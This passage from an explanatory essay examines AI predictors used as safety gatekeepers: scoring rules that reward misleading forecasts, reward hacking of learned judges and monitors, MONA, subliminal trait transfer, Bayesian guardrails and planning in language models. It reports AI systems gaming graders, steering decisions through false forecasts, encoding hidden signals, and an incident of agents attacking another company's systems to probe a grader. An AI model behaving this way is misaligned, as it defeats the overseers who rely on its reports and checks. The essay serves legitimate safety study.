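| 20% (false) | 25% (honest) | B | 0.188 |

The predictor gets a better score by understating design A's chance of success. The false forecast doesn't lower its score because the firm never builds A, and B is easier to predict because it will probably fail. The numbers come from an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who used the logarithmic score and got the same result.

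In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule (one that doesn't favour particular outcomes) can ensure that a single predictor has no reason to mislead. The predictor can gain by making the best option look bad whenever a worse one is more predictable.

The same problem affects decision markets, in which traders bet on what would follow from each option and the prices determine the choice. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) notes that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse option to win, and concludes that using such markets for real decisions appears hard in general.

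A gatekeeper has an incentive to reject designs, because designs that nobody builds add no penalties. Rejection isn't always safe, though. In Hudson's hospital example, patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying, which extra care would lower to 20%. A predictor that forecasts a risk of death above 90% even with the extra care leads the hospital to withhold it. The predictor's expected penalty is then 0.09, compared with 0.16 if the patients get the care, because their outcomes are easier to predict without it.

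As with other forecasts that influence their outcomes, the choice among forecasts that would each come true is a danger only if training or selection compares forecasts by the results they lead to. One remedy is to stop requiring that scoring treat all outcomes alike, and to reward the predictor according to how good the outcome is. But this requires someone to specify how good every outcome is, and it gives the predictor an incentive to favor some outcomes over others.

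The other well-known remedy is to choose partly at random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes decision rules that give every option some chance of being chosen. Suppose the firm builds the better-looking design 99% of the time and the other 1%, and divides the predictor's penalty by the probability it had assigned to building that design. The expected penalty is then the sum of the expected penalties for both designs, whichever one looks better. Honest forecasts give 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. Understating A at 20% raises the total to 0.5275, so the predictor no longer gains from it.

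The drawback is that the firm sometimes has to build the worse design. Penalties on those rare occasions count a hundred times as much, which makes the scores very noisy. If the chance of building the worse design were smaller, the firm would need far more data. A gatekeeper would have to give some chance even to the options it exists to block, and Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random.

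### Making predictors compete

Hudson's own solution uses at least two predictors and scores each against the other. With two predictors and the Brier score, it works out as

score of the first = penalty of the second − penalty of the first.

With more predictors, each one's score depends on how its penalty compares with the others' average. The scores always add up to zero. If one predictor steers the firm toward a design that is easier to predict, the others benefit just as much, so none gains an advantage.

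The firm also needs a suitable decision rule. In the main version, it takes the most favourable forecast for each design and builds the design with the best of these. Suppose both predictors understate design A at 20%, so that the firm builds B and both score zero. If one switches to an honest 50%, the firm builds A, and the honest predictor gains 0.09 because its penalty is 0.25 while the other's is 0.34. Suppose instead that both overstate design B at 60%, so that the firm again builds B. If one switches to an honest 25%, the firm still builds B because it relies on the other's 60%, and the honest predictor gains about 0.12.

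The main theorem shows that this works in general at equilibrium, where no predictor can improve its score by changing only its own forecasts. If all the predictors know the true probabilities, honest forecasting is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best option and has honest forecasts for it. A second theorem shows that zero-sum rules of this form are the only symmetric rules that can achieve this. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

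The decision-maker can handle a large number of options by splitting them into two halves, asking for forecasts for each half, keeping the better half and repeating. With this method, the pump firm could compare all 1,048,576 possible selections from its twenty designs in 20 steps. This makes it practical to ask about detailed decisions, which leave less room for influence than vague ones.

### How far competition has been tested

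Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated network determined the true probability of each outcome, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences acted on the forecasts. To make manipulation as likely as possible, Hudson had the training take into account how each forecast affected the decision. Hudson compared ordinary scoring with two zero-sum versions. One scored the model against an identical copy. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model.

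With ordinary scoring, the model became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because it steered the decision toward predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With either zero-sum version, accuracy and results kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate decisions. Zero-sum training with dropout reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. Training against an identical copy did about as well as removing the reward.

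These results support the method, but they don't test the main theorem directly. The simulated decision-maker chose partly at random, giving better-looking actions a higher chance, while the theorem is about someone who always takes the best-looking one. This randomness gives the model feedback on every action, which a gatekeeper doesn't get.

### Whether competing predictors could guard a gate

Zero-sum scoring has an advantage over scoring a single predictor on the results of its own verdicts, because it removes the gain from rejecting good designs. In the hospital example, if one predictor claims that patients will die even with extra care, a second can forecast a 20% risk of death with that care, persuade the hospital to treat them, and easily outscore the first.

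The forecasts for rejected options can still be wrong. In the two-design example, the firm builds A, and the forecast for B can be anything from 0% to 50% without giving either predictor a way to gain. The logarithmic score would at least rule out a forecast of 0%, because it gives an infinite penalty if B gets built and lasts. A firm that only wants the best design may not care about these errors, but a gatekeeper's users may want to know how dangerous a blocked action was.

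Hudson shows that choosing partly at random can make honesty strictly better for these options too. Unlike the earlier remedy, this one doesn't require giving every option a chance, so the firm can choose only among designs it would be willing to build and never build the ones that look catastrophic. The forecasts for the excluded designs then remain unchecked.

Taking the most favourable forecast is also a strange policy for a gatekeeper. If one predictor puts the chance of serious harm at 1% and the other at 40%, the firm would rely on the 1% and let the action through. This works in equilibrium because a predictor that is too optimistic loses, but only after the harm occurs. With two predictors, the firm can average the forecasts instead, as long as its preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. The average is 20.5%, so the 15% rule would block the action.

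The most demanding assumption is that all predictors know the true probabilities. Real predictors will know different things, and relaxing the assumption is still future work. Hudson is less concerned about this when both forecasts come from the same model. But two copies of a model also share its mistakes. If both overlook the same flaw in a pump, each scores zero and neither can raise its score by exposing the flaw.

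Competition also gives little protection against predictors that already share a goal. Under ordinary scoring, a false forecast about a pump that the firm builds lowers the predictor's score. Under zero-sum scoring, two predictors that give the same false forecast both score zero, as they would if both were honest. Each could score higher by forecasting honestly while the other did not, but copies that expect each other to act alike might not do this. The method removes one reason to manipulate people, so it works best for predictors that have no other reason to do so.

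## What happens when the predictor's scores train or select another system

How often a gatekeeper's mistakes cause harm depends partly on where the proposals it reviews come from. Human engineers who know nothing about how the predictor works will find one of its blind spots only by chance. A design program trained on the predictor's estimates will find them more often.

### A veto and a training signal

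In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe the predictor as a veto. An agent proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor estimates the chances that the patch will repair a flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness. The scaffold then allows or blocks the patch. This arrangement doesn't require the agent to learn from the verdict.

Even when the pump firm's gatekeeper only vetoes proposals and nothing is trained on its verdicts, more dangerous proposals get through as the total number grows. Suppose 1% of the proposals are dangerous and the gatekeeper misses 1% of those. The firm can then expect 0.01 misses in 100 proposals, and 10 misses if a fast design program submits 100,000.

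Picking the best-looking design is riskier than passing every acceptable one. Suppose the firm generates a batch of designs and builds only the one with the lowest failure estimate. If the dangerous designs that the gatekeeper misses get the lowest estimates of all, the firm will build one whenever the batch contains one. If one design in 10,000 is of this kind, the chance of that is about 1% for a batch of 100 and 63% for a batch of 10,000.

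Suppose the firm trains its design program and rewards it only for passing the gate. The program gradually stops proposing designs that the gatekeeper rejects. In every 100,000 proposals, the 990 dangerous designs that the gatekeeper used to catch disappear, while the 10 that it misses remain. The miss rate among dangerous designs has risen from 1% to 100%, although about as many dangerous pumps get through as before. The firm could easily mistake this for success, because the gatekeeper no longer rejects anything.

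The number of dangerous pumps rises if the missed designs also receive more reward than the safe ones. This is likely if the firm rewards low cost as well, since leaving out a safety margin tends to make a pump cheaper. If each round of training makes the missed designs 10% more common relative to safe ones, they make up about 1,170 of every 100,000 proposals after 50 rounds, and more than half after 97. The predictor still has no goal and gives the same output for each question as it did at the start, but its errors now affect which pumps the firm builds.

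The sparsity argument is less reassuring when a design program learns from the predictor's estimates. Bengio and colleagues keep the predictor's training free of any signal that could guide it toward harm, but the estimates can give the design program such a signal. Errors that are scattered and unconnected in the predictor can then appear together in the program's designs. Bengio and colleagues' theorem does not cover misleading questions, which a program trained on the estimates can produce even if no one intends it to.

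### Optimizing against a learned score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of this effect, made with reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. Human grading would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons, optimized a language model against the smaller models' scores, and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true score.

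They used two methods: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both, the true score rose at first and later fell, while the learned score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the true score followed the formula

true score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it is back where it started. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and then confirmed it for values up to 60,000. More data gave a higher true score and less of a decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

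The decline in true quality points to errors other than random noise, such as features that raise the score without making the answer better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists wordiness and flattery among the biases of AI judges. If a learned score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score would still improve quality, though by less than the score rises. When the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of each gain in score is a real gain in quality.

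*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such a score as a weighted mix of true acceptability and an irrelevant feature. Suppose the pump firm's score is 70% reliability and 30% neat paperwork. Design A has 0.9 reliability and no paperwork, so it scores 0.63. Design B has 0.5 reliability and perfect paperwork, so it scores 0.65. Weak optimization chooses the two designs about equally often, for an average reliability of about 0.7. Strong optimization almost always chooses B, and the average drops to about 0.5.

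The amount of data behind a score limits how much anyone can gain by optimizing it. In a simplified model, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the score, K is the KL divergence allowed, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow at most 5.4σ. Raising K well beyond the logarithm of M does not raise this limit and may make the answers worse. The predicted relationship closely fit the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. If something similar holds for pumps, doubling the firm's archive would add little room to optimize safely.

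Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the rise in missed cases directly. Small language models solved school mathematics problems, and another language model judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. The judge's approval was the reward, and the judge never changed. Wang set a threshold at which each judge initially accepted 80% of correct solutions, then tracked how many wrong solutions passed. The table gives results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

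| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Wrong solutions accepted late in training | Model's accuracy at the start | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% | 33% | 2% |

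Some of the accepted errors were simple. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution that was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. When Wang instead rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for correct answers, the model's accuracy rose by about five points, so the judge's score had been limiting its progress. The smaller model made no detectable gain under either reward.

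Keeping the judge well ahead of the model it grades may not prevent the model from exploiting it. In Wang's experiments, a pairing with a wider capability gap reached the main threshold for judge hacking 3.5 times sooner than one with a narrower gap. How deeply the models exploited a judge depended more on the judge's accuracy than on the gap. Wang tested only 12 pairings of very small models, so could not formally separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's accuracy.

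Limits on training can reduce how much a system exploits its scores. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to raise its score with meaningless formatting, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Penalizing either steep gradients or large departures from the original model prevented most of this. Training with a weaker judge and the gradient penalty gave results as good as training with a stronger judge and no gradient penalty.

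These experiments involve only wrong answers, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes provably ends in catastrophe once the system is capable enough. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. The paper also finds that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. By this reasoning, the pump firm has to monitor the capability of its design program as closely as the accuracy of its predictor.

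### AI judgements in current AI development

AI developers already train systems on the scores of other AI systems. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) name AI judges as one of two methods that much of post-training now relies on. Post-training is the stage in which developers refine a basic language model. According to Wang, developers use AI judges' scores as rewards for tasks where nobody has written an exact check.

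Developers can also use AI judgements to choose between versions of a system. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop in which an optimizer rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps changes that a judge scores highly. The optimizer found that the judge heavily weighted certain keywords, so it had the agent add a standard preamble full of them to every explanation. The explanations scored higher but were no more informative. The developers had tuned this kind of judge on 15 cases until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 it matched only 51.9%.

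Companies also use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that these monitors are either small networks trained to recognise particular harms, which a more capable agent might get around, or full-scale language models, which may not be honest. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, expects companies to move to fully automated AI research in which the AI monitors itself and flags nothing. Bengio's most urgent request to companies is that they not let an untrusted AI design the next generation.

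A 2026 incident shows how much effort agents can put into satisfying a grader. Lu and Bengio report that OpenAI's agents found a shortcut to the answers during a cybersecurity evaluation and believed that an automated grader would reject answers obtained that way. About 700 agents took part in an attack on another company's systems, mainly to learn how the grader worked. The grader checked only whether the answers were correct, so it would not have rejected them for using the shortcut.

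These accounts show that using a predictor's scores as a training signal, the riskier of the two uses, is already routine. None of them establishes how often a laboratory lets an AI's estimate determine which model or experiment it pursues next.

### Approval that does not wait for results

Suppose the firm's design program first writes a test plan for a pump and then designs a pump to pass it. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from both steps, so the program can learn to write an easy plan because this will help it later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training the program on each step separately, with

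reward for a step = immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what it leads to. The program can still learn long-term plans, but only ones that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to influence later situations and rewards. The program still has an incentive to influence the approval itself.

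Experiments tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivial tests, so it earned high rewards for poor code. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better code.

In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision using only the new text. In the constructed data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the new text. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality. In the third setting, an agent in a simple simulated world learned to block a camera to collect a reward twice, but not with MONA.

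The protection disappears if the approval depends on results. In one version of the loan experiment, approval depended on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made from each summary. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this influenced the copy's decision.

If the firm asks how likely a test plan is to end in an approved pump, a predictor that forecasts consequences well will assign a higher probability to an easy plan. Training on that probability would bring back much of the incentive that MONA removes. It would be safer to ask whether the plan covers the ways the pump could fail.

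MONA does not prevent the program from exploiting a blind spot in a single step, because the program is rewarded immediately for a design whose failure estimate is too low. MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, and developed it for much more capable ones.

### Traits that pass through training

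A system can also pick up traits from its judge or teacher that have nothing to do with the task. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported one such effect, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines it. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, have it continue lists of numbers, and train a student model on only the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names cats more often than it did before training.

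Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that came before the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in 13% when there were none. The rate before training was about 9%.

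The original effect required the teacher and student to share a base model. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites later work in which traits passed between model families, even after researchers had paraphrased the entire dataset. According to *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a biased judge can also pass on a trait without writing anything, just by choosing which of two answers is better, which conveys one bit per example.

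Kim and Choi's experiments come closest to using a predictor as a training signal. A student model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model that had been made to favor one animal scored them. The score was the probability the judge assigned to each list. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same student with a judge that favored a different animal. In 17 of 48 experiments, the student's preferences clearly shifted toward its own judge's animal. The shift disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the score that differed between the two judges.

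The shifts were small, roughly a 7% change in the relative likelihood of the two animals' names, and often had no visible effect on the student's answers. Kim and Choi detected no shifts when the judge came from a different model family. Judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers could also pass on those tendencies, some of which showed up in the student's answers.

A predictor without goals has none to pass on. But if a predictor has a leaning that nobody has noticed, systems trained on its estimates could acquire it, and inspecting the designs might not reveal it. This is a reason to use different base models for the predictor and the design program.

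### A cautious bound on harm

Bengio has proposed several defences against agents that exploit a guardrail's errors. The one with the most complete mathematics is in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). The guardrail relies on the most pessimistic theory about the world that is still plausible, instead of averaging over all theories.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of serious failure if the theory is true |
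|---|---|---|
| The pump wears normally | 70% | 1% |
| The seal ages quickly | 25% | 5% |
| The alloy corrodes | 5% | 60% |

The average forecast is 4.95%, so the pump passes the firm's 15% rule. The first version of the cautious guardrail multiplies the two numbers in each row and uses the theory with the largest product, which is the corrosion theory. It therefore estimates the risk at 60% and blocks the pump. If the data are independent draws from a fixed process, this estimate never falls below the true risk once the firm has collected enough data, but the firm can't use the theorem to work out when that point has been reached.

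The second version does not need independent data. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk among the theories it has kept. In the example, an α of 0.1 drops the corrosion theory and gives a risk of 5%, while an α of 0.04 keeps it and gives 60%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result is never below the true risk, provided that

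α < δ × (starting probability of the true theory).

If the true theory had a prior probability of one in a thousand and the firm wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.00005. The guardrail then has to account for theories with tiny probabilities, and it may block almost everything.

Unlike an ordinary gatekeeper, this theorem gives a single guarantee that covers all proposals at all times, so the chance that the guarantee fails does not grow as a design program searches through more proposals. However, the theorem limits only the risk of each design, and small risks can add up over many designs.

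The proof also requires exact probabilities for every theory, but a neural network can only approximate them. A design program could search for where the approximation is wrong. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues lists this as an open problem: how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

Another problem is that the data contain only recorded harm. A theory about harm and a theory about recorded harm make the same predictions until the recording first fails, so no earlier data can distinguish them. The cautious rule can help because it keeps both theories when α is small enough. If the theory about real harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block even the first attempt.

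The researchers tested the guardrails only on a toy problem. An agent chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion. This imitates situations where profit conflicts with safety. With a small α, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, and with an α close to 1, it let through many that caused explosions. With values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average forecast. The agent chose actions for their expected reward but was never trained to get past the guardrail, so the test provides little evidence about how the guardrail would perform against a design program trained to get past it.

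### Abstention and joint training

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio accepts that a separately trained agent could learn to exploit a guardrail, especially if it had information about which actions the guardrail had rejected before. One of his responses is abstention, in which the predictor would estimate how reliable its answer is and the system would reject any question on which the answer is too uncertain.

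If abstention caught 90% of the misses in the earlier example, 100,000 proposals would yield one miss instead of ten. Training on the verdicts would then favour the designs the predictor is confidently wrong about. Bengio and colleagues (2026) prove that, with enough computing power, the predictor will almost never be highly confident when the exact posterior is not. But this result is about how often such questions come up, and a design program changes which questions come up. Abstention also adds to the firm's missing outcomes. Bengio has a method for training the uncertainty estimates, but the 2026 paper reports no test of it.

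His more ambitious answer is to train the agent and the guardrail together. He considers a fully adversarial contest hopeless because no guardrail will be perfect, but developers who train both sides can avoid optimizing the agent in areas where the guardrail is uncertain. He proposes a single neural network that developers can query both for which action to take and for how likely an action is to cause harm. The agent would start from the predictor's estimates of which actions would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, much like the planner the pump firm built from repeated questions.

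Bengio said in April 2026 that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety argument can also show that such an agent is extremely unlikely to achieve a harmful goal that would be hard to reach by chance. The 2026 paper covers only the predictor, so it does not prove or test this claim.

If the agent and its guardrail share one network, the agent cannot become much more capable than the guardrail, which matters because a weak guardrail is easier to exploit. But the two may have the same blind spots, and the experiments on subliminal learning suggest that traits pass most easily between closely related models. Bengio expects the agent to need about as much computing power as the most advanced current systems, which LawZero cannot afford alone.

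Joint training would not protect the guardrail that LawZero plans to offer first, because other companies will already have trained the agents it checks. Those companies could keep its verdicts out of their training data and limit how many proposals an agent can submit. The guardrail would then only veto proposals, though an agent that could see which ones were rejected might still learn from the rejections during a task.

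## What experiments on language models show about goals learned from fixed data

Nobody has built a large version of the predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe, which starts from random weights and learns to match the Bayesian posterior. The nearest existing system is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text from a fixed archive. The comparison is imperfect because a base model learns what people write rather than what is true. But if training on fixed data tends to produce planning or goals, base models should show signs of it.

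### Preparing for later words

A language model predicts a text one word at a time and can reuse what it computed at earlier words. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, considered two reasons why a computation at one word might help with later ones. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes something that isn't useful yet because it will be useful later. The other, called breadcrumbs, is that whatever helps predict the next word also happens to help with later words.

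To tell these apart, they changed the training. Normally, an error in predicting word 15 also adjusts the calculations at word 10. Their "myopic" training blocks that adjustment, so the calculations at each word are trained only to predict the next word. A model that relies on pre-caching should therefore predict less accurately when trained this way.

The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each step, a small network received a random number x. With probability p, the right answer was the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it was the current number. A two-layer network has difficulty computing ten sines at once, so it does better to compute each sine early and store it. With ordinary training, the network learned to do this even when p was 1%, although about 90% of the stored values would never be needed. Its scaled error was 0.096,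 compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

The result was much weaker on ordinary text. A 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design had an average logarithmic penalty of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A model that could see only the current word scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier words. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but that comparison is harder to interpret because those models had already undergone normal training before the experiment.

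*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also found evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation in Google's Gemma 2. The internal features that looked most like pre-caching contributed less than others to predicting words further ahead.

### Planning toward a particular word

Researchers have since looked for plans inside models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it.

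In one test, five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Features representing "accountant" were already active before the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had got the article wrong.

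The models did less well on rhyming couplets, which require planning further ahead. The largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers pushed it toward a different rhyme, the line ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it led up to the new ending no better than the original words had.

Whether and how far ahead a language model plans depends on the model and the task. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku ended a couplet with "like a starving rabbit", but wrote "a powerful habit" when researchers suppressed its features for "rabbit". According to *What's the plan?* (2026), a feature for the coming rhyme is active at the line break in Gemma 2 9B, but a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that models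 plan only a few words ahead when following a grammar, and further when finding a path.

Many of these models had been trained further after learning to predict text, so Hanna and Ameisen also tested base versions of Qwen-3. The base versions chose "an" slightly more reliably than the others but did worse at choosing between "is" and "are" in a task that involved subtraction. Training on fixed text therefore seems enough for at least the simplest kind of planning.

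### Why this is not steering

During training, a language model doesn't choose any words, because the next word comes from the archive whatever the model forecasts. Its forecast can still depend on words that come later. Suppose an author is 70% likely to write "accountant" and 30% likely to write "bookkeeper". The correct forecast for the article before that word is then 70% "an" and 30% "a", and the model has to work this out from the likely later words. This may look like acting for the sake of a later result, but it is an inference about a sentence that somebody has already written. The same calculation starts to affect the text only when a program picks a word from the forecast and feeds it back to the model.

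Pre-caching also works only within the current calculation, lowering a later penalty through numbers stored in the network rather than through its output's effects on the world. A planner of this kind needs only what Cohen and Hutter call the narrow model, in which its choices affect nothing beyond that calculation.

These experiments therefore support the LessWrong essay's intermediate claim that capable predictors learn to direct their own computation toward accuracy, but not its final claim that such a predictor will manage engineers and computers in the same way. A predictor trained on the posterior would probably contain similar mechanisms. For example, it might work out whether anyone will inspect a pump before estimating whether the pump will fail. Finding a plan inside the predictor would not by itself show that the predictor had a goal.

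Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason planning is still weak in the models they studied. If a model doesn't plan for "accountant" and so fails to predict "an" before it, training supplies the correct "an" anyway. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan. This is a hypothesis, but it fits Bengio and colleagues' view that the kind of training matters as well as the model's capability.

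### Where a model keeps its current goal

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained to follow instructions. Each prompt listed two to four small programming tasks. Attention heads are the parts of a network that read information from earlier words, and the researchers found 122 whose output represented the next task. They could get a correct description of the task from that output more than 90% of the time, three tokens (words or parts of words) before its code began. When they copied the output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the same task in C++ about 87% of the time.

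The model seemed to keep rereading the instructions and comparing them with the code it had written so far. It did not carry this goal forward from word to word. When the researchers changed what a larger set of 250 heads read in the instructions, the model switched to a different task about 94% of the time. The explanation is incomplete, because changing the heads' record of progress had the predicted effect only about 57% of the time, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads.

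A goal that a model rereads from its instructions disappears when the instructions change. The hidden planner in the LessWrong essay would need an aim stored in its weights and ready for use on every question. The coding experiment didn't test for such an aim, so it can't rule one out, but it does suggest a way to search a predictor for one. The researchers tried the same heads on a model made broadly harmful by training on risky financial advice, and the descriptions often matched the tone of the answer the model was about to give. They report only examples, without a success rate.

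### Whether models take on what their data describe

LawZero warns that a model might pick up goals from its training data even without a reward for influence. In the most direct test, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI.

The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it situations with two possible actions. The bad action usually offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. There were two sets of these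 questions, and the synthetic documents covered only the situations in the first.

| Training text | Bad actions, first set | Bad actions, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Stories of good AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to new situations, unlike the small effect of stories of bad AI. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, and with a prompt asking for such behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on stories of good AI. The model trained on stories of bad AI also did better than the unfiltered one.

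Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also tested the models with questions that were simple choices, not with tasks in which a model could carry out a plan.

It is also unclear whether the base models acquired goals. Given the prompt "You are an AI assistant", a base model predicts what such an assistant would do next. Tice and colleagues describe their questions as measuring how the model predicts an assistant will behave. A fall from 45% to 9% may therefore be a change in the model's predictions about AI rather than in its goals. Those predictions become behaviour when someone treats them as the assistant's decisions.

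This matters less for a predictor that only estimates whether statements are true. Stories about devious AI might change its estimates about AI systems without changing its estimates about seals. Questions about its own answers are an exception. If the archive is full of claims that AI predictors understate risks to get designs approved, a predictor might expect its own answer to be too low and then give that low answer, unless the question supplies the released number.

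### Whether labels would help

The Scientist AI is also supposed to learn from contextualized data, which record who said what. LawZero cites a finding by Anthropic that training on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes AI systems more likely to reproduce it, and argues that contextualization prevents this. Neither Anthropic's finding nor the four models in the table test that prediction, because they involve a different kind of training.

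The evidence is mixed. Many of the synthetic documents were written as news articles, lectures or science fiction, so a reader could tell that someone was describing an AI. They still changed the models' answers, which suggests that hints about the source are not enough when a model still learns to imitate the text. But Tice and colleagues cite work on "inoculation prompting", in which explicit context for bad behaviour in the training data can stop a model from generalizing it.

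A direct test would train two matched networks on the same stories, one on plain text and the other on labelled records that leave open whether the stories are true. If labelling works, both networks should learn what people say about AI, but only the one trained on plain text should start to behave like the AI in the stories.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It compares two ways of predicting a system's behaviour. One assumes that the system pursues a particular goal with some level of skill, and the other assumes that it acts at random. The score is

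average log-probability under the best goal-based model − average log-probability under random choice.

In one example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes toward it 80% of the time. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50 under the goal-based model and −0.69 under random choice, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

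On this measure, a system provably scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. A predictor that is still learning from a fixed archive therefore scores zero for every outcome in the world, even if it contains a hidden planner. The measure becomes useful only once the predictor can affect some outcomes, and then it can wrongly indicate a planner where there is none.

Suppose half of the pump firm's designs are safe and half are dangerous. An honest predictor puts every safe design below the 15% threshold and every dangerous one above it. Assuming that it wants safe pumps to be built is enough to predict its behaviour perfectly, so the predictor gets the maximum score of 0.69 even though it has no such goal.

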